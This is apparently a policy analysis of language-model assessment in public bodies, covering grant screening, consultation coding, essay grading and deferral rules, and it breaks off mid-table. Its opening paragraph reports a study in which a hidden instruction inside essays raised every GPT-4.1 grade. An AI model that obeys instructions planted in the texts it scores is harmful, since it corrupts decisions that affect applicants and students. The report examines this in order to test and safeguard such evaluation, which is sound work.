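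Agreement on past texts is also weak evidence of how a model will score texts whose writers know it will read them. Morley and Walland knew of no exam-marking study that had tested hidden instructions to award full marks, but Karjus and colleagues have since run one. They added a one-sentence instruction of this kind to 100 ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 grade them again, using a prompt with no protection against such instructions. Every score rose, by 6.43 points on average and by 16 at most. They also had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays and then grade them, and 19 received full marks. Of the 764 student essays, one human grader had given full marks to only seven and the other to only two. No human graded the 20 generated essays, so they may have been very good, or GPT-4.1 may favour its own style.

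### Responses to public consultations

Governments also use models to sort responses to public consultations. The model assigns each response one or more themes from a list, such as "cost" or "safety". Evaluators usually use the F1 score to measure how closely the model's themes match a reviewer's. F1 combines precision with recall (another name for sensitivity). If the model assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, precision is 1, because both of the model's themes are right, and recall is 2/3, because the model missed C. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8.

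The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a tool based on Google's Gemini models, in which several runs vote on each theme. Compared with people who had sorted about 9,100 responses without seeing its output, the tool had an F1 of 0.75. It found most of the themes that people had found (recall 0.90) but also added many that they had not (precision 0.71). On live consultations, where researchers started from the tool's output and changed whatever they disagreed with, the F1 was 0.93 on 720 responses. Seeing the tool's output may not explain the whole difference, because the consultations were different and the department had improved the tool in the meantime. The 0.75 is the better estimate of how closely the tool matches people who work independently.

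The department also reports that, in the blind test, the tool and the human coders agreed 93% of the time on whether a theme applied to a response. That figure is high partly because most themes are absent from most responses, so even software that never assigned a theme would usually agree with the coders. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 in the same test.

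According to the Department for Transport, the tool generally agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, or better. But paid online workers, trained for the task by the researchers, did the human coding for eight of the ten questions compared. On another question, the tool did better than the people, but they had started from its output. On the remaining question, two of the department's own researchers coded 50 responses independently and reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while the tool reached 0.60 with the human coding. One question is limited evidence, but this result suggests that a tool can match paid online workers and still fall short of specialists.

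The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar claim about Consult, another British government tool that uses language models. The evaluation covers 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult's F1 score was 0.816 against one reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. The Incubator, the government team that built Consult, concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

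The comparison cannot support this, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. Reviewers left 73% of the answers unchanged. Two reviewers who each did this independently would both leave the same answer unchanged only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they also made many identical changes, they would agree with each other less often than with Consult, whether or not Consult was right. A fair test would need two reviewers who had not seen Consult's answer.

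Errors on single responses may not matter much in a consultation, because officials mainly want to know which concerns are most common. The reviewers' changes moved the main themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. Makinson and colleagues (2025), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, found much the same when the Scottish Government used Consult for a consultation on cosmetic procedures. The F1 was 0.76, but the ranking of themes was nearly identical to the reviewers' ranking. Single errors do matter for the flood plans, because each wrong category affects a particular municipality.

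Local planning authorities have begun to use similar tools. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), reports that PlanAI cut the time to analyse consultation responses in Greater Cambridge from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. To judge whether the saving is worthwhile, an authority would also need to know how often the tool misreads a response.

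### Testing whether a model can stand in for an assessor

None of these measures has an agreed level at which a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does.

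In the invented example, three experts (Anna, Ben and Carla) and the model each judge the same 100 flood plans as adequate or inadequate. The test starts by leaving out Anna.

1. For each plan, the ministry counts how many of the other two experts agree with the model, and how many agree with Anna.
2. Say the model does better than Anna on 8 plans, Anna does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Anna on 88% of plans, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 92%.
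3. The ministry deducts an allowance from Anna's 92%, because her time costs much more than the model's. A statistical test then checks whether the model's 88% is higher than what remains by more than chance would explain.
4. The ministry does the same for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the model beats at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three, it passes.

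The model clearly beats Anna with an allowance of 20 percentage points but not with 10, because a sample of 100 plans leaves too much room for chance. The model agreed with the other experts slightly less often than Anna did, so it can pass the test even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues justify the allowance by the cost and effort of human work. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs thousands of labels and bears the consequences of a few wrong ones. In the invented example, the ministry saves the money but the municipalities bear the consequences, so the ministry should set a small allowance before it sees the results. Calderon and colleagues also say users can require the model to beat more than half of the experts when the stakes are high.

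The test was run on ten datasets with six models. On nine of the datasets, at least one model, though not necessarily the same one each time, passed with at least one version of the prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. A ministry that tries many models and prompts on the same 100 plans may find one that passes by luck, so it should confirm the result on new plans.

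The test measures agreement with the other experts, so a model that overlooks the same things they do will pass. The test also averages over all cases. If 5% of municipalities rely on a regional evacuation plan, about five of the 100 test plans will come from such municipalities, and a model could misjudge all five and still pass.

Many public bodies could not run the test on their existing records, because they divide cases among many assessors and no three people have judged the same cases. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such records by checking whether agreement among assessors stays at least as high, within a statistical margin, when the model replaces a person.

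### Would newer models do better?

The models compared here date from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger ones are now available, so the published figures probably understate what a model can do today, although the results so far do not show steady progress. In the British grant study, the smallest Gemma 3 model did much worse than the largest, Gemma 3 27B, but the two reasoning models also did worse than the 27B model. On the Estonian ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1's scores were further from the human graders' scores than those of the older GPT-4o. When the Department for Transport changed models, it had to rewrite its prompts and test the tool again.

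A ministry therefore has to test its chosen model on its own cases, and repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model. In the invented example, testing the model with three experts on 100 plans takes 300 expert judgements, compared with 2,000 if one expert read every plan.

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any model can match their scores. If reviewers agree as little as the British ones did, even a perfect model's scores would have a correlation of only 0.70 with the average of three reviewers' scores. Using six reviewers per case would raise this limit to about 0.81. A clearer rubric might also raise it and, unlike extra reviewers, would make decisions fairer even if the ministry never used a model.

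## Which cases must an expert see before the decision takes effect?

Even a model that usually agrees with experts misjudges some cases, but it can't save experts much work if they review every case. A public body therefore has to decide which cases an expert sees before the applicant gets the result. The choice depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and whether anyone would notice the error later.

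### Errors that no later step corrects

If a research funder lets a weak application through screening, peer reviewers can still turn it down, and the mistake wastes only their time. But nobody looks again at a good application that the funder rejects at screening.

For this reason, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, compare screening tools mainly by the share of good applications they keep. They used 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected the rest. One tool searched for keywords chosen by hand to match the programme's priorities. The other was a language model, which the study does not name, told to decide whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

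| 959 Indian proposals | Keyword matching | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the tool kept | 370 | 244 |
| Wrongly excluded (the committee had selected them) | 68 | 175 |
| Wrongly kept (the committee had rejected them) | 115 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The language model wrongly excluded 54% of the proposals the committee had selected, compared with 21% for keyword matching. The two methods' accuracy figures are much closer because accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly kept and wrongly excluded proposals.

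Nagarajappa and colleagues reasonably conclude that a more sophisticated tool is not necessarily better for screening, but their result doesn't show that language models are worse at this task in general. The researchers had added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and the model and the rules together kept only 244 proposals. Even if all 244 had been among the committee's 323, the tool would have missed 79. A looser setting might have done much better. The researchers also sometimes call the 323 proposals "fundable", but the committee had only sent them to peer review, so nobody knows how many of the 175 would have won a grant.

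The same data suggest that it would be safer to exclude only the proposals that both tools reject. Both rejected 495 proposals, more than half of the total. Excluding only these would have lost at most 68 good proposals, because keyword matching alone lost no more than that.

For the flood plans, the greater risk is instead a wrong pass. A municipality can appeal if the hypothetical ministry wrongly fails its plan, but a poor plan that passes may face no further check until the next flood. A public body therefore has to determine which result ends the review, rather than assume that rejections are the dangerous ones.

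If software can exclude a funding application on its merits during pre-screening, it is making a final decision about that application. Some advice to funders overlooks this. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) supports AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. This advice is sound for tasks such as sorting applications by subject, but a wrong exclusion at pre-screening is harder to correct than a poor score from one of several peer reviewers. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook developed with 13 research funders, stresses that it does not advocate automated funding decisions. A funder that adopts this position has to apply it to pre-screening as well.

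### Two funders that screened with AI

The La Caixa Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, has people check every exclusion. Its biomedical programme receives hundreds of applications a year and funds roughly one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who helped to build or run the system, describe it in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. It uses three small language models trained on the full text of past applications and their peer-review scores. The models sort each new application into a bottom, middle or top class by its similarity to past ones. Unlike GPT-4o, they cannot write, and they don't apply a written rubric.

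The system flags an application only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at it. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the application goes to peer review like the others.

Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, an extract from a report in Nature, gives the figures for the 2025 round. The system flagged 122 of 714 applications, the two reviewers reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Of the 638 applications that went to peer review, 34 won funding. A representative of the foundation said it was removing proposals with "no chance of being finally selected".

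These figures don't show whether that was true of the 76. No specialist assessed those applications in full, so nobody knows whether any would have won. If they had been as good as the applications that went to peer review, about four would have won (76 × 34 / 638). They were probably weaker, but the 2025 figures don't show by how much. The 46 reinstatements also don't prove that the reviewers caught every mistake.

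An earlier trial provides better evidence. In 2022 the foundation ran the models in the background while all 546 applications went through the usual peer review. The models flagged 116, of which the reviewers would have reinstated 30. About 80 applications reach the interview stage each year, so 116 average applications would have produced about 17 interviews. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report only one flagged application that reached that stage, which is good evidence that the models find weak applications. But that application won a grant, even though both reviewers had confirmed its removal.

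In 2023, the first year the system affected real decisions, it flagged 98 of 493 applications, and the reviewers reinstated 35 of them. One of the 35 reached the interviews but did not win. As of 2024, applicants the foundation rejected at this stage could not appeal, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call their major concern.

 

The British cybersecurity network CRANE let AI reject half of the applications to its latest funding call without any human check, Times Higher Education reported on 25 September 2026. The call offered about £580,000 in total and at most £50,000 per project. On 5 October, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE would redo the review for all applicants.

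CRANE (2026) warned applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment. It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could easily take this to mean that a person would read every application, even though a panel can make all the final ranking decisions without seeing the half that the software has removed.

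CRANE's documents do not name the product or model it used. The call document mentions only "AI tools", and CRANE's slides for applicants add that their use would be "subject to institutional limitations". Neither makes clear whether the tool was a language model. Without its name and instructions, outsiders cannot judge whether it suited the call's seven criteria, which included novelty and value for money.

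If the reviewers do not know which applications the AI rejected, CRANE can use the reassessment to count how many of those applications people would have kept. The La Caixa Foundation lacks this kind of evidence for its 76 rejections. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call as closed but does not give this count.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder, which also funds CRANE, plans to test AI-assisted assessment on past applications first. The trial will compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions UKRI already made, so an error cannot lose any applicant a grant. AI-assisted assessment is one of eight measures UKRI has announced, to apply from October 2026, that should help it at least halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031.

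Researchers already have some material for such tests. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, UKRI is opening up data on up to 2,000 past proposals. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project led from the Open University, worth about £200,000, that tests AI in four roles on funded and unfunded applications. One role is to remove low-quality proposals, and another is to act as a third reviewer alongside two people.

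A test on past applications can show how many funded projects the AI would have rejected, but not whether it was wrong to favour an application that the panel turned down, because nobody carried out that project. The test also cannot show how applicants would write if they knew that software would read their work. Even after a good result, UKRI would need a background trial on a live call, like the one in Barcelona.

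Two of UKRI's other measures could also lose good applications, though neither involves AI. UKRI is testing whether its staff can reject applications before peer review. It will also manage demand more actively for calls that are likely to be popular, which Salmon says usually means limiting how many applications each university may submit. He cites a UKRI-commissioned review, which warned that universities may have less experience of selecting projects. If a university drops a good idea, the funder never receives it and cannot count the loss as an error.

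### Weighing the cost of a review against the loss

A ministry can decide which cases to review by comparing what a review costs with what it is likely to prevent. It sends a case to an expert when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the expert would change the result, L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the cost of the review. Without a review, the ministry can expect an average loss of p × L per case. With one, it pays c.

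In the invented example, the model failed 666 flood plans, 126 of them wrongly. If experts miss nothing, the chance p that a review finds an error is 126 / 666, or 19%, so they need 5.3 reviews on average to find one error. The model passed 1,334 plans, 60 of them wrongly, so p is 4.5% and experts need about 22 reviews per error. If experts overlook some errors, they need more reviews per error in both groups.

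Suppose a review costs €500 and either error causes €10,000 of damage. Reviewing a failed plan then prevents an average loss of about €1,890, far more than the review costs. Reviewing a passed plan prevents an average loss of about €450, slightly less than the review costs. The ministry would therefore review all the failed plans and none of the passed ones.

The conclusion about passed plans changes, though, if a wrongly passed plan does more than about €11,100 of damage, which is plausible when the plan's evacuation route runs through the flood zone. Nobody can put an exact figure on this risk, but the ministry only has to decide whether the damage is likely to exceed €11,100. If it can't check every plan, it should start with the passed ones when a wrong pass does more than about 4.2 times as much damage as a wrong failure.

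The ministry pays for the reviews, but the municipalities and their residents bear most of the loss from a wrong decision. Wrongly failing a plan even saves the ministry a grant. Officials who count only the ministry's costs would therefore set L far too low and review almost nothing. The ministry should include the losses of everyone affected in L and publish the figure so that municipalities can dispute it.

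Letting L rise with the number of residents may also be unfair to villages, because experts would review the cases from large towns while villages would get only the model's assessment. The ministry can avoid this by using the same L for every municipality, but it would then prevent somewhat less damage overall.

The rule also assumes that the expert's result is correct. This assumption is reasonable for a missing annex, which any reviewer can find, but less so for grant applications if reviewers agree as little as the British ones did. An expert who changes the model's result may then be replacing one doubtful judgement with another. In such cases, p should count only changes that correct an error, and the ministry should subtract the harm from changes that introduce one.

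### Using the model's confidence to choose cases

The averages of 19% and 4.5% cover very different plans. The model's result may be almost certain for a plan that contains no evacuation routes but little better than a guess for another plan. In deferral by confidence, the ministry accepts high-confidence results and sends the others to an expert.

Software can measure a model's confidence by prompting it for a percentage, reading the probability it assigns to the word "inadequate" before writing it, or running it repeatedly and counting how often the result stays the same. The measure is calibrated if it matches the share of correct results, so that 90% of the results with 90% confidence are right.

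If the confidence q is calibrated, the chance of an error is 1 − q. The ministry should send a plan to an expert when (1 − q) × L > c, where L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs €500 and an error costs €10,000, an expert should see every plan with a confidence below 95%. If an error cost €50,000, the threshold would rise to 99%.

The La Caixa Foundation uses a simple form of deferral, flagging an application only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In the 2022 trial, at least one model put 216 applications in that class, but all three agreed on only 116, so the other 100 would go straight to peer review under this rule. Even when all three models agree, two people still check the application. The Portuguese household scheme, by contrast, had no reported confidence filter for the items that its software cleared.

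However, three models that agree are less reliable than three independent experts. In the trial, the models put an average of about 164 of the 546 applications (30%) each in the bottom class. If their choices had been unrelated, all three would have put only about 15 of the same applications there, but they agreed on 116. Much of this agreement presumably reflects real weaknesses in the applications. Some may reflect shared blind spots, because all three models learned from the same past applications and two are versions of the same underlying model.

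Repeated runs of one model have the same limitation, because a mistake the model makes on every run looks like certainty. For example, a model that never received the annex with the evacuation maps would report the maps as missing each time, with high confidence.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated overall and still not show which cases need an expert. Suppose another model assessed the 2,000 flood plans with 95% confidence in each assessment. It was right about all 1,900 ordinary plans and wrong about all 100 that rely on a regional evacuation plan. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated, since 95% of its assessments were right, but a ministry that accepted assessments at 95% confidence would have sent none of the 100 to an expert.

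Deferral by confidence therefore works well for finding cases that are hard for the model, such as a plan with contradictory figures, but poorly for finding cases that the model misunderstands. The ministry also needs criteria for sending cases to an expert that don't depend on the model's self-reports.

### When the decision is hard to undo

The strongest of these reasons is the risk of a serious loss that nobody can repair later. CRANE could promise a new review because it noticed the problem before the projects were due to start. If the ministry discovers that it wrongly failed a municipality's project only after spending the year's grant money, the municipality may have to wait another year for its flood barrier.

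A funder's rules partly determine how final a rejection is. A researcher whom a funder wrongly rejects can often apply elsewhere or try again in the next round. But some funders limit resubmissions, a practice that Salmon notes is fairly common and can be very controversial. When a funder combines AI screening with such a limit, a rejection excludes the applicant for longer than one round, so an expert should confirm each rejection. Alternatively, the funder could exempt applicants whom the software rejected from the limit, which might cost less than the reviews.

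Approvals can also be hard to undo. UKRI plans to use interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards, where it wants more assurance before committing the money. In the flood-plan example, a ministry could likewise require an expert to read every plan from a municipality with a hospital or school in the flood zone, even if the model passed it.

Finality alone is not enough, though, since few people would want an expert to read every invoice to prevent a permanent loss of €69.

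### When the case is unlike earlier ones

Models that learn from past decisions are least reliable on cases unlike any of those they learned from. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues told the foundation's reviewers that the system might flag a proposal because it was unusually innovative. This may have happened in the 2022 trial, where the flagged application that won a grant differed greatly from what the programme normally funds. Some peer reviewers had thought its impact too local.

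The reviewers also voted to remove it, along with another unusual application that the models had not flagged and the foundation had added to their pile. That application won a grant too. The reviewers knew what kind of project normally succeeds, and that knowledge can count against an unusual project, just as the models' training can. A quick look by an experienced person therefore does little to protect novel work, which needs a full assessment, preferably by someone who knows the new approach.

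Novel applications may also become easier to mistake for bad ones. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing tended to resemble previously funded ideas and were four percentage points more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health. This is a correlation, and applicants who use AI may differ in other ways. But if more applicants write proposals that resemble past winners, a model trained on past winners will treat the remaining unusual ones as even greater outliers.

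Novel applications are hard to recognise without reading every application. If applicants could get an expert review by marking their own work as novel, most would do so. Software can measure how much a text differs from earlier ones, but it will also flag texts that are merely badly written or off topic. These errors are acceptable if a flag only leads to a review, because experts then waste some time on poor applications but also see the rare good one.

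When a language model applies a written rubric, a criterion that does not fit the case is the warning sign that an expert should review it. For example, the rubric might ask for a maintenance schedule for flood barriers when the town is moving all its houses away. The ministry could ask the model to report such criteria, then send those plans to an official who is allowed to depart from the rubric.

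### When experts disagree about the criteria

Accuracy is a weaker reason than it seems for having an expert decide whenever a criterion is open to dispute. Suppose two experts disagree on 30 of 100 plans about whether the municipality weighed costs and benefits well enough. If the ministry sends each of these 30 plans to one of the two, the result will depend on which expert gets the plan. That expert will often change the model's result, which makes p look high, but the other expert might have changed it back.

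The ministry should first try to settle the dispute for all plans, for example by requiring a municipality to give a reason for each measure it ranks in its top three. If the ministry cannot agree on a clearer criterion, it needs several experts to discuss the plan.

A better argument for human judgement here concerns authority. When a criterion leaves room for choice, someone has to choose between defensible answers and defend that choice to the municipality. A model can write a justification, but it can't take part in an argument about what the ministry ought to value and then change the ministry's practice. This supports mandatory review when the disputed criterion decides the result, but not when the plan would fail anyway, for example because it has no evacuation routes.

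### When the score is close to the threshold

Small errors change the result only near the threshold. Suppose a flood plan needs 60 points to pass, and the model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If all true scores are about equally common, a plan that the model scores at 58 has a 34% chance of deserving to pass. At 50 points, the chance is only 2%. If a review costs €500 and wrongly rejecting a plan costs €10,000, the ministry should review failed plans that scored 52 or more, because their chance of deserving to pass is above 5%.

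This way of saving reviews is attractive because the ministry already has the scores. But the consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in competitive funding calls often concern mid-range applications. An AI tool that reliably spots very good and very bad applications may therefore help little with the choices that matter most.

Whether errors near the threshold are the least harmful depends on whose losses the ministry considers. If a funder picks the 35th-best application instead of the 34th, science loses almost nothing, but the applicant in 34th place loses the whole grant. Similarly, a municipality whose flood plan deserves 61 points but gets 58 loses its eligibility just as completely as one whose plan gets 20.

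Expert review near the threshold also helps only if the expert can distinguish close cases better than the model. At the La Caixa Foundation in 2020, applications moved an average of 3.8 places in a ranking of 12 between the written peer review and the interviews. The interviews may have provided new information, but the shift suggests that neither ranking could reliably separate closely ranked applications. Some of the foundation's reviewers proposed a lottery among the applications that pass the first screening. The foundation refused, partly because about 30% of the applications that reach peer review are still immature. A lottery limited to the few applications just above and below the final threshold would avoid that problem, but the foundation has for now ruled out lotteries after peer review too.

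A result can be wrong even when the score is far from the threshold. The calculation above assumes random errors of about 5 points, but a missing annex can lower a plan's score by 30. If the ministry reviewed only failed plans with at least 52 points, a good plan that scored 35 because the model never received its maps would fail without a review. In the invented example, reviewing all 666 failed plans would find it and would cost €333,000. A narrower rule would be cheaper, but the ministry could rely on it only if it knew that large errors of this kind were rare.

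## How can reviewers find errors that fall repeatedly on the same kind of case?

An expert who reads one flood plan can see that the model misjudged it, but not whether the model makes the same mistake on every plan of that kind. To find that out, reviewers have to compare error rates across many plans. In the invented example, 400 of the 2,000 plans come from small municipalities and 1,600 from large ones. In both groups, 30% of the plans are truly inadequate, and the model rates 90% of those inadequate. But its treatment of adequate plans differs greatly between the two groups.

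| Invented example | Small municipalities | Large municipalities | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Truly adequate plans | 280 | 1,120 | 1,400 |
| Adequate plans that the model fails | 70 (25%) | 56 (5%) | 126 (9%) |
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 93.5% | 90.7% |

An adequate plan is five times as likely to fail if it comes from a small municipality. The overall accuracy of 90.7% does not show this because small municipalities submit only a fifth of the plans.

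If 20 experts split the 666 failed plans evenly, each reads about 33, including three or four wrongly failed plans from small municipalities and about three from large ones. Even an expert who corrects all of these errors sees nothing unusual in those numbers. Each error also seems to have its own explanation, such as a short evacuation chapter in one plan and a reference to a neighbouring town's shelter in another.

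### Where such errors come from

One cause of these errors is a vague category in the prompt. If the rubric asks for "sufficient staff" to run an evacuation but doesn't define "sufficient", the model might require a full-time emergency office and fail every municipality that relies on volunteers.

A more explicit rubric helps. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to open questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the choice of grader. It was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with only the official answer. Without either, it fell to 0.63, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. But this measures only agreement between graders, so graders that all misread a criterion the same way would count as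 reliable. Many criteria for flood plans also have no official answer, although the ministry can at least state whether volunteers count as staff.

A model can also score a plan on its style and length rather than its quality. This could disadvantage a small municipality that can't afford a consultant, because it may submit a shorter, plainer plan. However, a correlation between length and score does not prove that length itself raises the score, because longer answers often contain more of what the rubric asks for. In Lin's test, longer answers to the same question scored higher, but a comparison between the writers gave no sign that length itself raised scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) likewise traces systematic errors mainly to differences in strictness.

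In a country with several languages, the model's scores may depend on the language of the plan. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight models rate the same content in 23 languages, using professional translations. Languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models that rated texts against a written rubric gave the Hindi and Hebrew versions up to half a point more than the Italian, French and Spanish ones.

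When models returned only a number, without using a rubric, and a single threshold applied to all languages, the share of texts that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For GPT-4.1-mini, which used a rubric, the gap was 14 to 20 points. The models could still usually pick the better of two texts in the same language, so a test of their rankings would have missed the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that models may also judge less accurately in low-resource languages. A region with a minority language might therefore get too many poor plans approved.

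Errors also arise when the rubric measures a stand-in for the real target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. A rubric that counted emergency-office employees would similarly underrate a village whose volunteers could evacuate everyone in an hour.

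Past decisions can distort the data too. Suppose a town escaped damage in the last flood because the ministry had sent engineers beforehand. Software trained on the damage records would rate the town as safe, even if it would be in danger without the engineers. Zhang and Coston asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write prediction software for problems of this kind. Without a hint, the six older models never solved the problem in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer ones solved it in 23% of their responses on child welfare and 2% on healthcare. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not deal with it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, nearly all responses were right. The models in this test were writing prediction software, not scoring documents, but a ministry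 would face a similar risk if it had a model derive a rubric from past approvals.

Finally, a new model version can change the standard for every later case. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Anthropic's Claude Opus rated as acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 5.5. Two Google models differed by 53 points on 60 papers. On about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, while 31% of the human reviews were favourable. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap. If the ministry's supplier made such a change in June, a municipality's result could depend on whether it applied in May or July.

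### Experts who score without seeing the model's result

To measure any of these errors, the ministry can have experts audit a random sample of passes and failures without seeing the model's scores or reasons. Otherwise, the model may influence the judgements it is measured against. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 online workers labelled texts, and some of the workers saw suggestions from a model. When the researchers evaluated the model against labels from assisted workers, its F1 score for some categories was up to 0.56 higher than with labels from unassisted workers. Trained experts may be harder to sway, but the ministry doesn't have to rely on this if it can withhold the model's scores and reasons.

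Blind scoring can reveal errors that nobody suspected, because the experts judge the whole plan rather than look for one particular fault. But it misses errors that the experts share with the model. If both distrust volunteers, for example, the experts will agree when the model wrongly fails a plan for relying on them.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an independent expert compared how three human coders and five language-model systems had coded messages from school educators, without knowing which coding was whose. The expert preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time and the model coding 48.5%, a difference that chance could explain. For several categories, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the model's reading. As a partial check, the ministry could give another expert both judgements on each plan where its experts and the model disagree, without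 saying where the judgements came from. That expert may be wrong too, but won't favour a judgement because a colleague made it.

### Error tables by group

The ministry can use the blind judgements to calculate error rates for each group it has recorded, such as plans from small municipalities, plans from one region or plans that refer to other documents. It should compare plans from different groups that the experts rated alike, because the groups may differ in quality.

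*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) shows that an overall figure can hide errors that fall repeatedly on the same kind of case. Gayed had a version of Gemma 3 27B, trained on 480 scored essays, grade 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, by writers with 11 different first languages. The model put 77.8% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters did. Agreement was slightly higher for Japanese speakers (79.1%) than for German speakers (76.5%), so these figures give no sign that the model treated Japanese speakers worse.

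Among the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model marked down 48% of those by Japanese speakers and 14% of those by German speakers. The share was 44% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers together, and 21% for French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers together. The overall figure did not show this difference because most of the Japanese speakers' essays were in the medium band, where the model agreed with the raters on 92% of them.

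Gayed gives two possible explanations. One is that the model responds to habits of writing that the rubric does not penalise. The other is that the model is slightly too strict with everyone. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, so if East Asian writers' essays were mostly 4s and European writers' mostly 5s, this strictness would push more of the East Asian essays out of the band. The public data contain only the bands, so they can't show which explanation is right. A ministry can avoid this problem by recording its experts' full scores as well as "adequate" or "inadequate".

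Automated scoring does not always treat groups differently. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no general bias by gender or language in the automated scoring of a French language certificate. Small differences by language appeared only among essays where agreement between the human raters was weak.

The ministry can also break the errors down by criterion. In British-style local government, for example, a model might score staffing too harshly and every other criterion correctly.

 

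*Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026) reports a pattern of repeated errors in a language model's ratings in local government. On six of seven criteria, the researchers could not distinguish the model's ratings from those of human graders. On the seventh, conciseness, the model avoided the lowest rating and favoured the middle of the scale.

A table can't reveal a group that nobody recorded, and it is unreliable for small groups. A random sample of 100 flood plans would contain only about 14 adequate plans from small municipalities, so the ministry may need to sample extra plans from such groups. A table also doesn't show what causes the gap. Small municipalities may have shorter plans, more volunteers and more references to regional documents, and any of these could be the cause.

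### Pairs of documents that differ in one feature

The ministry can look for the cause by changing one feature of a plan and scoring both versions. It might replace "six employees" with "six trained volunteers" and leave the rest alone. If the score falls across many such pairs, the wording about staff is the cause.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, used such pairs to test whether writing style affects grades. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways, with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. They had two models grade the answers and instructed them to ignore grammar and style. Llama 3.3 70B still took an average of 1.90 points out of 10 off the informal essays and 1.35 off those with non-native phrasing.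 Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20 and 0.90. The penalties in mathematics and programming were small.

The result is a good reason not to rely on an instruction to ignore style, at least where a criterion calls for judgement. Slang might make an argument less precise, so the two versions of an essay may not be equally good, but this is less plausible for the non-native phrasing.

Pairs of answers can also show whether a model rewards length or content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test with padded and shortened answers. A model that scores only on length rates the padded version higher, but one that scores on content marks down the shortened version and gives no credit for padding. Three of the five models favoured padding to some extent, while Claude tended to mark it down. All five could recognise a complete answer, so that ability does not rule out a bias towards padding. The ministry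 would need to test its own model for this bias.

Planting known flaws in good documents shows what a model overlooks. Thorne and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, did this with six real applications to EPSRC, the British funder of engineering and physical sciences. They designed 42 alterations and checked whether the model's review criticised the resulting flaw. They tested the model, GPT-OSS-20B, in three setups: reading the whole application at once, reviewing groups of sections separately, and simulating a "council" of five reviewers with different priorities, whose comments a chair then combined.

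| Planted flaw | Example | Whole application | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
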